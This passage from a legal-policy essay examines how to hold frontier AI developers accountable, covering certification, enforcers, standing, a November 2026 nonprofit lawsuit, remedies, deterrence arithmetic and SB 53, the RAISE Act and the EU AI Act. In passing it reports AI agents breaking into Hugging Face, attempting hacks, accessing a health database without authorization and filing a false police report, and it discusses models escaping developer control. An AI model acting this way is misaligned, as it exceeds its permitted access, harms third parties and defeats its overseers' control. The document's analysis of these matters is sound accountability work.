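This might work if the market had dozens of developers and several certifiers of similar size. But if three of the five largest developers used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate to do it. Ball calls the power "a blunt instrument" meant for serious misconduct. Officials would also usually use it only after somebody had been hurt. Letting the commission assign certifiers would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it would remove most of the competition that Ball values.

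The California bill shows how hard it is to win support for the bargain. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become a certifier and had Ball as a fellow. The original version gave certified AI near-total immunity from claims for injury and property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the pedestrian's family could not sue the taxi company or the developer. The bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which plaintiffs could rebut with evidence.

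The bill later lost even that legal protection for certified companies, which was absent from the provisions that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in July 2026. BSA, a software industry group, complained in August that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. The bill became law on September 9, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary system for independent verifiers. Without immunity, companies have less reason to seek a lenient certificate, but they also have less reason to seek a rigorous one, and developers may not apply at all.

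Ball's bargain and a public duty could coexist, but their aims conflict. Certification protects the company from people it may have harmed, whereas an audit under the duty is meant to help someone hold the company to account. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would give companies "something for nothing". If a legislature wanted both, it should at least ensure that a certificate never blocked a claim by the duty's enforcer.

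### Compliance on paper

Even honest auditors may learn little if the company controls what they see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how a company can meet every visible requirement and still leave much of the danger in place.

In the model, an AI developer decides how open to inspection its system will be and how much effort to put into reducing harm. A business that has bought the system then decides how closely to monitor it. The probability that usable evidence of a problem comes to light is

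p(t, m) = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where t is the developer's openness, m is the customer's monitoring, and α and β measure how much each of them helps. The expression "exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. If there is no openness and no monitoring, the probability is zero. More of either raises it, but each addition helps less than the one before, and the probability never quite reaches 1.

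Disclosing evidence exposes the developer to penalties, so it discloses only the minimum its customers require. A customer that would find it expensive to change suppliers monitors less, because it cannot credibly threaten to leave and so has little use for bad news. The developer then has less reason to make the system safe.

Burnat and Davidson work through an example in which the probability of harm is 60 percent if the developer makes no effort. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the probability falls only to 37 percent. Lower switching costs reduce it to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The developer is equally open to inspection in all three cases, so a regulator who checked only whether it had met the documentation rules would see no difference.

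The model's main result is that strong enough independent audits lead the developer to reduce harm to the level that is best for society, however hard it is for customers to leave. But the equations multiply the effect of an audit by the size of the penalty, so even the most thorough audit has no effect if the penalty is zero.

The model uses invented numbers and covers one developer at one moment. That developer cares only about sales, costs and penalties, whereas a real one might fear a scandal or want to avoid hurting people. The model therefore cannot show how common such behavior is. It does explain why a legislature should not treat published policies and test reports as proof of safety. It also explains why auditors need access that the company cannot narrow, since an auditor who depends on the company's goodwill would add little.

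### France's mission companies

France has had a working version of several of these steps since 2019. A company that becomes a *société à mission*, or mission company, writes a purpose and specific social and environmental objectives into its articles. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, monitors progress. It can demand the documents it needs and reports to the shareholders every year. Companies with fewer than 50 employees may appoint one person instead.

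An accredited independent verifier also examines the company, usually at least every two years. The verifier can see relevant internal documents and must give a reasoned opinion on whether the company has met its objectives. The company must publish this opinion. If it is unfavorable, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to order the company to stop calling itself a mission company.

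This goes well beyond what Delaware requires of public benefit corporations, but the company's management chooses the verifier, so it can still pick a friendly auditor. The company also picks its own objectives, and the mission committee can criticize a decision but cannot stop it.

More than a thousand companies have adopted the form, most of them small. There is little evidence on whether verification has changed how they behave, and no well-known company appears to have lost the title in court. The most famous case is the food company Danone, whose shareholders voted to adopt the form in June 2020 with more than 99 percent in favor. Nine months later, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change, after activist investors complained about poor financial results. Danone remained a mission company, but its mission committee had no say in who ran the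 company.

If a French court finds that a mission company has failed to pursue its objectives, it can take away that title, but this law gives the court no power to make the company pursue them. For an AI developer, losing the title would be much cheaper than accepting a $300 million delay.

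## Who could enforce the duty, and with what remedies?

A public duty on AI companies would need an enforcer with a reason to sue. It would also need a remedy that costs the company more than it gained from the breach, which the French law lacks.

### Six possible enforcers

**Investors** can already bring derivative suits, although those who want to sue over a public benefit corporation's mission must own a minimum stake. A pension fund that invests across the whole stock market also owns shares in water companies, hospitals and insurers, so a reckless AI release could cost it more than it earns from the developer. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued Meta's directors, arguing that they should have considered the harm to investors' other holdings. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2024 because directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company.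 A legislature could change the rule, but even a diversified fund would have little financial reason to sue over harm that doesn't affect share prices.

**State attorneys general** can sue without a financial stake and can demand documents before they do. Several have already sued OpenAI without a fiduciary duty to rely on. Florida's James Uthmeier did so in June 2026, and in September he asked a state court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. He argued in his motion that the defendants, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, "have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI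 Development* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, seeking penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

These suits also show how elected officials choose their cases. Most of the allegations concern children, self-harm and violence, which voters already worry about, and Florida even objects in its motion to ChatGPT's use of the first person. All nine states sued OpenAI but not its competitors. OpenAI's complaint that policy should cover "the entire AI industry" is self-serving but fair, since enforcement against one company helps its rivals. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans.

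**A specialist regulator** would be the best informed, because it could require reports before a release, assign auditors and hire people who understand the results. Existing agencies are less well equipped. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to reports that the Federal Trade Commission and the European Union's AI Office have demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to them. Because the companies employ most of the experts, a new agency's staff might depend on them for advice and hope to work for them later. A president could also appoint a head who didn't believe in the duty, as happened with broadcasting.

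**Private parties who sue with an attorney general's permission** are called relators. California already allows relator suits involving charities. An outside group that wanted to sue OpenAI there over its charitable mission would ordinarily need the attorney general to make it a relator. The group would supply the lawyers and money, while the attorney general screened out frivolous cases. But an attorney general who won't sue may also refuse to let others sue. In 1977 a British campaigner, John Gouriet, wanted to stop postal workers from boycotting mail to South Africa. The attorney general refused permission without giving reasons, and the House of Lords held that courts could not review the refusal.

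**Nonprofits** can bring cases that would cost more than they recover, and some have spent years studying these companies. But they usually know only what companies publish or employees leak. They also depend on donors, who may prefer dramatic lawsuits to winnable ones. A rival developer could also quietly fund a suit.

**People affected by a model** have a strong reason to sue once it injures them, and dozens of private suits against OpenAI are already under way. Before an injury, each person's stake is usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. If anyone could sue, companies would also face contradictory demands. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a suit in which AI users accuse four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

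| Enforcer | Reason to sue | Access to information | Risk of capture or misuse | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Losses on their shares | Some company records | May sue because a company was too careful | Derivative suits, sometimes with a minimum stake |
| State attorney general | Protecting residents and winning votes | Subpoenas, but little technical expertise | Partisan or selective cases | Broad under state law |
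| Specialist regulator | Its legal mandate | Reports, audits and inspections | Dependence on the industry, and political appointees | Set by statute |
| Private party with permission | A cause, or a private dispute | Little before suing | The attorney general may refuse for political reasons | Comes from the attorney general |
| Nonprofit | Its mission and publicity | Public documents and leaks | Donors' or rivals' interests | Varies by state and is difficult in federal court |
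| Affected person | Compensation | Little before suing | Weak suits brought to force a settlement | Clear after an injury, doubtful before |

The regulator should probably have the first chance to enforce the duty because it would know the most, but it should not be the only enforcer. Under the federal Clean Water Act, a citizen who wants to sue a polluter must give the government 60 days' notice and cannot sue if officials are already pursuing the case diligently. A similar rule for AI would be a good compromise because it would let nonprofits act when the regulator did nothing. The statute would also need a faster route for emergencies, since 60 days is far too long to wait when a company plans to release a model within days.

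### Risks that everyone shares

The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". To have standing, plaintiffs must show that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury of their own, that the defendant's conduct is responsible for it, and that a court order would probably help. An interest in seeing companies obey the law is not enough.

Congress cannot remove the injury requirement by letting everyone sue. The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue, but in Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992) the Supreme Court held that conservationists who objected to American support for projects abroad lacked standing. Two of the group's members had visited the habitats of endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but they had no definite plans, so the Court found no imminent injury. A federal statute that let anyone enforce a public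 duty on AI companies would face the same obstacle.

A harm can still count if many people share it. In 2007 the Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, because rising seas were taking land that the state owned. AI presents a greater difficulty because its worst harms haven't happened. The Court has required a future injury to be "certainly impending" or at least a substantial risk. Some judges accept statistics as proof. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, because the extra radiation could be expected to give skin cancer to two to four of its nearly half a million members. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that a particular AI model will help someone poison a town's water. Lawyers are skeptical of suing to prevent an AI catastrophe, according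 to the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

State courts don't have to follow these rules. California's Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on the public's behalf. After lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, voters limited private suits in 2004 to plaintiffs who had lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending isn't part of the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter view the following year, saying in a case brought by doctors opposed to an abortion pill that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". The same spending can therefore give an organization standing in a California court but not in a federal one.

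### The November 2026 suit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued in a San Francisco state court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and its Foundation, and SpaceX's AI division. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer, who organized the coalition against OpenAI's restructuring.

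The complaint opens with the break-in at Hugging Face. It lists other incidents involving AI agents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It argues that the companies know they cannot reliably control their models and have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

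The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs say that it covers five things:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves;
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe;
- running models that break into other people's computers;
- running models that their developers could lose control of.

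They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. This claim is presumably meant to satisfy California's standing test.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want two court orders. The first would forbid each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best one on the day the suit was filed. The second would stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

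The suit doesn't depend on a fiduciary duty. The Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses in general, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that a company promised to serve the public or that its directors put profit first. The law therefore applies to Google and Meta in the same way as to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the suit succeeded, it would weaken the argument for a new duty, because nonprofits would already have a way to challenge dangerous conduct.

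The suit will be difficult to win, though. No statute appears to forbid building artificial general intelligence, so the plaintiffs must show that it violates some other law. Hacking is a crime, but a judge would have to decide whether a company is responsible when its agents hack against instructions. The nuisance theory has some support in California, where an appeals court held in 2017 that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes. They later settled for $305 million. But that case concerned the cost of removing an old hazard, whereas this one seeks to stop an industry from developing new products. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the plaintiffs' evidence of safety problems persuasive but the orders they seek much harder to justify.

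California judges sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to set policy for a whole industry. The term "more capable" is also hard to apply to a model that is better at chemistry but worse at translation. A judge enforcing the model duty could issue a much narrower order, such as one requiring the company to hold back a particular model until it finished a test named in its safety plan.

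No company had filed a response by November 13, and no court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

### How closely would a court look?

Once a case gets to court, the result depends heavily on the standard of review, which determines how much a judge defers to the company. In the earlier example of a model that helps people attack water-treatment plants, the directors might read the engineers' report, discuss it for an afternoon, add a filter that blocks most of the dangerous requests, and release the model on schedule.

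Under the business judgment rule, the company would almost certainly win, because the directors were informed and the enforcer would have to prove bad faith or a conflict of interest. A public duty with this standard would hold boards liable for ignoring the danger, but not for considering it and proceeding for profit.

A court applying a reasonableness standard would ask whether a sensible company could have decided the filter was good enough. Delaware courts already examine directors' decisions in roughly this way when a board resists a takeover, because the directors may be protecting their own jobs. In the AI case, experts would testify about how easily attackers could bypass the filter and what other developers do. Common practice should not settle the matter, since an entire industry can be careless. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, an appeals court held a tugboat company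 liable because its tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned the crews, even though few tugs carried them.

The strictest option would make the company prove that its decision complied with the duty. Delaware courts do something similar when people who control a company make a deal with it for their own benefit. In 2024 a judge canceled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth up to $55.8 billion, because the defendants had failed to prove that it was fair. In the water-treatment case, the company would lose if the evidence about the filter was evenly balanced. Putting the burden of proof on the company suits AI cases because the company has most of the evidence. But nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker, so a judge might end up deciding which models the public may have.

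A legislature could set different standards for different decisions. It could put the burden of proof on a company that skipped a required test, hid results from the regulator or released a model despite an auditor's warning. Courts could review other decisions about catastrophic risk for reasonableness, and the business judgment rule could still cover prices, hiring and ordinary products. This would give companies a strong reason to finish their tests and listen to their auditors.

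### What a court could order

The mildest remedy is a declaration, in which a court states what the law requires or that a company has broken it. It would help if a company and its regulator disagreed about whether a safety plan required a certain test. A declaration does not force anyone to do anything, but a company that ignored one would struggle to claim later that it had acted in good faith.

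An injunction orders a company to do something or to stop. It is the most valuable remedy for this duty because a judge can issue it before anyone gets hurt, within days in an emergency. Speed is crucial because once a company has published a model's weights, no court can recover every copy. A judge might also need an independent expert to check that the company obeys.

Damages are a poor remedy when a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong, because nobody has a loss to recover. They may also be inadequate after a catastrophe caused by a model, since the losses could exceed everything the company owns. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's amended registration statement that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to underwrite the risk of a catastrophic AI incident.

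Another long-standing remedy in fiduciary law is to make people give up what they gained by breaching their duty, even if nobody lost anything. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of South Vietnam without submitting it to the agency for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim that the book contained any secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court held that Snepp had breached a fiduciary obligation and must hand over his profits. Similarly, if an AI company released a model before finishing a required evaluation, the enforcer would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The company might even have to give up the model itself. In 2021, after accusing the photo app Everalbum of deceiving its users, the Federal Trade Commission made it delete the algorithms it had developed with their pictures.

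A court could also remove directors, but this achieves little if the founders who elected them can choose similar replacements. Disqualification is stronger because it bars someone from running any frontier AI company for several years, so an executive couldn't move to a competitor and do the same thing there.

Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for abuse of corporate powers. Revocation would end the company's legal existence, but its models and chips would still be valuable, and a receiver would probably sell them to another developer, who might be less careful. Suspending the company's right to release new models would be a more believable threat and would do less harm to customers and employees.

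### An illustrative deterrence calculation

A penalty deters a company interested only in money if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

In the water-treatment example, a two-month delay costs $300 million in sales, so releasing the model one month early brings in $150 million. If the company has a 10 percent chance of getting caught and faces a $50 million fine, the expected penalty is $5 million, which leaves an expected gain of $145 million from releasing early.

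| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to cancel a $150 million gain |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1.5 billion |
| 25 percent | $600 million |
| 50 percent | $300 million |
| 100 percent | $150 million |

Making the company give back its gain is not enough to deter it unless detection is certain. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the company would gain $150 million and expect to return $15 million. A court would need to add a fine or order the company to pay back several times what it gained. Alternatively, better audits could raise the chance of detection. An increase from 10 to 50 percent would lower the necessary penalty by 80 percent. The maximum fine under California's frontier AI law, $1 million per violation, is far too small under any of these assumptions.

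The calculation treats all revenue as gain. If serving the extra customers cost $60 million, the gain would be $90 million and the necessary penalty at 10 percent would fall to $900 million. But a company that beats a rival to market may keep those customers for years, which would make the gain much larger than one month's sales. Real companies also worry about their reputations, and some of their leaders care about public safety.

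The people who make the decision respond to much smaller sums. Suppose an executive will get a $2 million bonus for releasing the model on time, but a ban from the industry would cost them $40 million in future pay. A 10 percent chance of a ban has an expected cost of $4 million, twice the bonus. A fine would have to be $1.5 billion to deter the company at the same chance of detection.

### Personal accountability in British banking

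Britain's Senior Managers Regime is a working example of this approach. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since 2016, senior managers at banks have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The regime now covers most financial firms. If a firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

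The original law would have required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this requirement in 2016, before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take those steps. The change shows how much resistance a legislature should expect if it tries to put the burden of proof on AI executives.

The case most relevant to AI involved TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, many customers couldn't use their accounts, and service didn't return to normal until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure the supplier running the new system was ready. Abarca had relied too much on the supplier's assurances. An AI executive who approved a release because the engineers said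 it was probably fine could be similarly at fault.

Regulators have imposed few public penalties on senior managers under the regime. One of the most prominent was against Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles in finance for approving a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. The penalty was for a lack of candor, which is easier to prove than bad judgment about risk.

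The regime may do more by changing behavior than by punishing people. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm reviewed it in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on how individuals behaved. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator. The regime is expensive to run, and in July 2025 the British government proposed to halve the burden on firms. An AI version would require a regulator with the power to approve executives, which no American agency has.

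### Would good directors refuse to serve?

The usual objection to personal liability is that careful, experienced people will refuse to serve as directors, leaving companies with people who are reckless or have nothing to lose. Directors who do serve may delay useful models to protect themselves. Delaware first allowed charter clauses that protect careless directors from damages partly for this reason, when directors' insurance had become scarce and expensive.

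Directors feared personal liability more than the actual danger warranted. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets, including those over the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Insurers or the companies paid nearly all the other damages and settlements. This does not fully answer the objection, because a new duty without those protections would be riskier for directors. But British banks still hire senior managers, even though those managers have faced the threat of personal fines and bans for a decade.

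A legislature can limit the risk to honest people by reserving bans and large fines for those who knowingly or recklessly broke the duty, capping other fines at a year's pay, and letting companies insure directors' legal costs. Directors who insisted on the required tests, read the results and recorded their reasons would then face little risk, and much less than under a vague duty to benefit humanity.

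The law should also reserve its heaviest penalties for the executives who control what part-time directors see, rather than for the directors themselves. If the part-time volunteers on OpenAI's safety committee had faced ruin for their mistakes, they would probably have resigned.

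## Would regulation or liability do the job better?

Holding directors to account is worth the trouble only if company law is a good way to protect the public, and some leading scholars of company law doubt that it is. They would rather have governments regulate AI companies directly or make them pay for the harm they cause.

### The case against using company law

One skeptic is Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he argues that society must rely mainly on outside regulation, because companies have profited before from dangerous new products such as tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline. He rejects as nonsense the theory that stockholders profit only after a company has paid everyone it owes. He says companies pay out profits along the way, and investors often make back more than they put in even if the company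 never pays for the damage.

Strine puts strictly enforced rules for the whole industry ahead of his advice for boards, such as setting up a committee of directors who understand the company's main technology. He compares business to a soccer match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half "just to survive".

Roberto Tallarita, another corporate law scholar, came to a similar view after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. Board Agenda, a magazine for directors, quotes his warning that corporate governance cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". Matteo Gatti explains the reasoning in a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. Company law deals with surprises by giving somebody the final say over the company's assets. This lets a board close a leaking factory, for example, but it is useless if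 nobody can turn the AI off. Tallarita therefore wants legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biohazards.

An uncontrollable AI would defeat a regulator as well as a board, so this is mainly an argument for acting early. Tallarita's better argument is that a company putting safety before profit would struggle to raise capital against less cautious rivals, and its employees could take what they know to one of those rivals, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. A duty that applied to every developer would largely avoid both problems.

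The most detailed criticism concerns directors' incentives. In 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an American business group, promised to run their companies for the benefit of all "stakeholders", including workers, customers and communities. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, dismiss the promise as largely public relations. Directors who keep the share price high are more likely to keep their seats and get invited onto other boards, while a low price attracts takeovers and rebellions by stockholders. Directors also get much of their pay in stock. At 20 companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's own board, stock made up 56 percent of outside directors' average pay, according to the paper. A duty to consider the public would not change these incentives.

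Bebchuk and Tallarita also have evidence from the many states that let directors consider stakeholders when selling a company. Corporate leaders covered by those laws bargained for more money for stockholders and for themselves, but made little effort to protect anyone else. In a related study with Kobi Kastiel, they found no difference between leaders whom the law allowed to consider stakeholders and leaders whom it required to. Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that such duties also do harm, by persuading the public that it no longer needs real regulation.

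This is strong evidence against a duty to balance interests, like the one in Warren's bill. It is weaker evidence against the model duty, which puts preventing a few dangers ahead of profit and gives an outsider the right to sue. Bebchuk and Tallarita acknowledge that courts could review how directors treat stakeholders, but doubt that anyone would want judges to do so in every dispute. Under the model duty, judges would do so only when mass casualties or the failure of essential services were at stake. But the model duty also comes with a regulator and an approved safety plan, which makes it much like regulation. The main difference is that it also forbids the company to put profit first.

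### Can a duty cover what a rule misses?

Supporters of a duty reply that legislatures write rules for the dangers they know about and can't revise those rules as fast as AI changes. A general duty would apply to a new danger as soon as someone discovered it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a good test of this reply. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

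- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the attackers in the water-treatment example ask the model how to break into a plant's control system, follow its advice and shut off the pumps. This does not appear to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many people lose their water, because the model has not helped with a weapon, acted without human direction or escaped anyone's control. The company would not have to mention the danger in the risk assessments it publishes when it releases the model.

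The model duty covers this case because it requires the company to protect the public from the failure of essential services, whatever the cause. The company could not release the AI model early to save $300 million in sales. So the reply passes the test, but mainly because the duty lists outcomes, whereas SB 53 lists methods. A legislature could fix SB 53 by adding one line. The model duty also has gaps, such as an AI model that helped thieves empty a million pension accounts, which it would not cover.

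Regulators can also use broad standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. Flexibility is therefore a reason to add a general standard to specific rules, but that standard doesn't have to be in company law.

### What the law already requires

SB 53 places its heaviest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, by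 default every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. An analysis from the California Legislature shows that late amendments narrowed the definition in this way and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. OpenAI may not have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, since there were no injuries and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

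New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the act has similar requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and also requires developers to file disclosures with the state. A new office in New York's financial regulator will be able to write further rules, which could help the law keep up with the technology.

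The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. The bill's maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. When Hochul signed it that December, her office announced maximums of $1 million and $3 million.

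The European Union's AI Act is the strictest of the three. It applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

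| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Main disclosures | Public framework and risk summaries | Public framework and filings with the state | Detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, with some public summaries |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
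| Outside assessment | Company describes its own approach | Company describes its own approach | Expected under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | None | None | European Commission can demand it |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with $40 billion in revenue would be $1.2 billion, four times the cost of the delay in the water-treatment example. California's maximum would be a third of 1 percent of the delay's cost. Neither American law requires a company to hold back a model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

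The EU's law has a different weakness. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, point out that it does not regulate boards directly, and worry that its documentation requirements could turn oversight into a formality. A board might approve extensive documentation on a model without asking whether to release it. A duty on the people making that decision could help in a way that requiring more documents could not.

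### Will Washington override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with it, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, or Congress has to pass a statute that replaces it.

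Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The Senate draft that Stan describes would also override state AI laws, but in return it would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. That could be a good trade for the public, since no state has that power now. A federal law that only suspended SB 53 and the RAISE Act would leave less evidence for enforcing a public duty.

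Neither draft appears to have become law. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though they think a federal standard is possible.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Unlike regulation, liability doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what a safe model looks like. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would have to prove that a model caused the harm but not that its developer was careless. The law already treats blasting with explosives this way because it can hurt people even when the blaster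 takes every precaution.

The bill would apply if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The numerical thresholds can cover a single event or a year's total. Several other provisions would make it hard for a developer to avoid paying:

- A developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own.
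- Every frontier developer that contributed to the model could owe the full amount, and could then seek a share from the others.
- A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.
- Contracts could not shift the cost to the businesses that use the model.

A state attorney general could also seek court orders and penalties. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability mainly on the ground that only the companies have the evidence of carelessness. Not needing that evidence is an advantage over the model duty's loyalty sentence, which requires proof of why a company acted. But the thresholds create an odd cutoff. If a model killed 99 people and did no other serious damage, their families would have to rely on existing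 law, which may require them to prove negligence or a defect.

Strine also favors strict liability, at least at first. Companies could later earn a defense by showing with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human decision-making alone. He thinks a company's failure to understand how its AI typically behaves should count against it.

The threat of liability should work well for accidents that a company can afford, but it works badly for the largest ones because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company owns assets worth $500 billion and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $500 million. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would therefore be worth buying for society but not for the company. If the possible damage were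 $400 billion, liability would at least make the company take all of it into account.

Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Strine would reduce the problem by making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries, and their individual investors liable if the parent could not pay. Investors would then have a strong reason to ask about safety, but many might refuse to buy the shares. The Institute's bill exempts passive investors, and it does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, but the law caps the industry's liability at that amount, so the public bears the risk of any damage above it.

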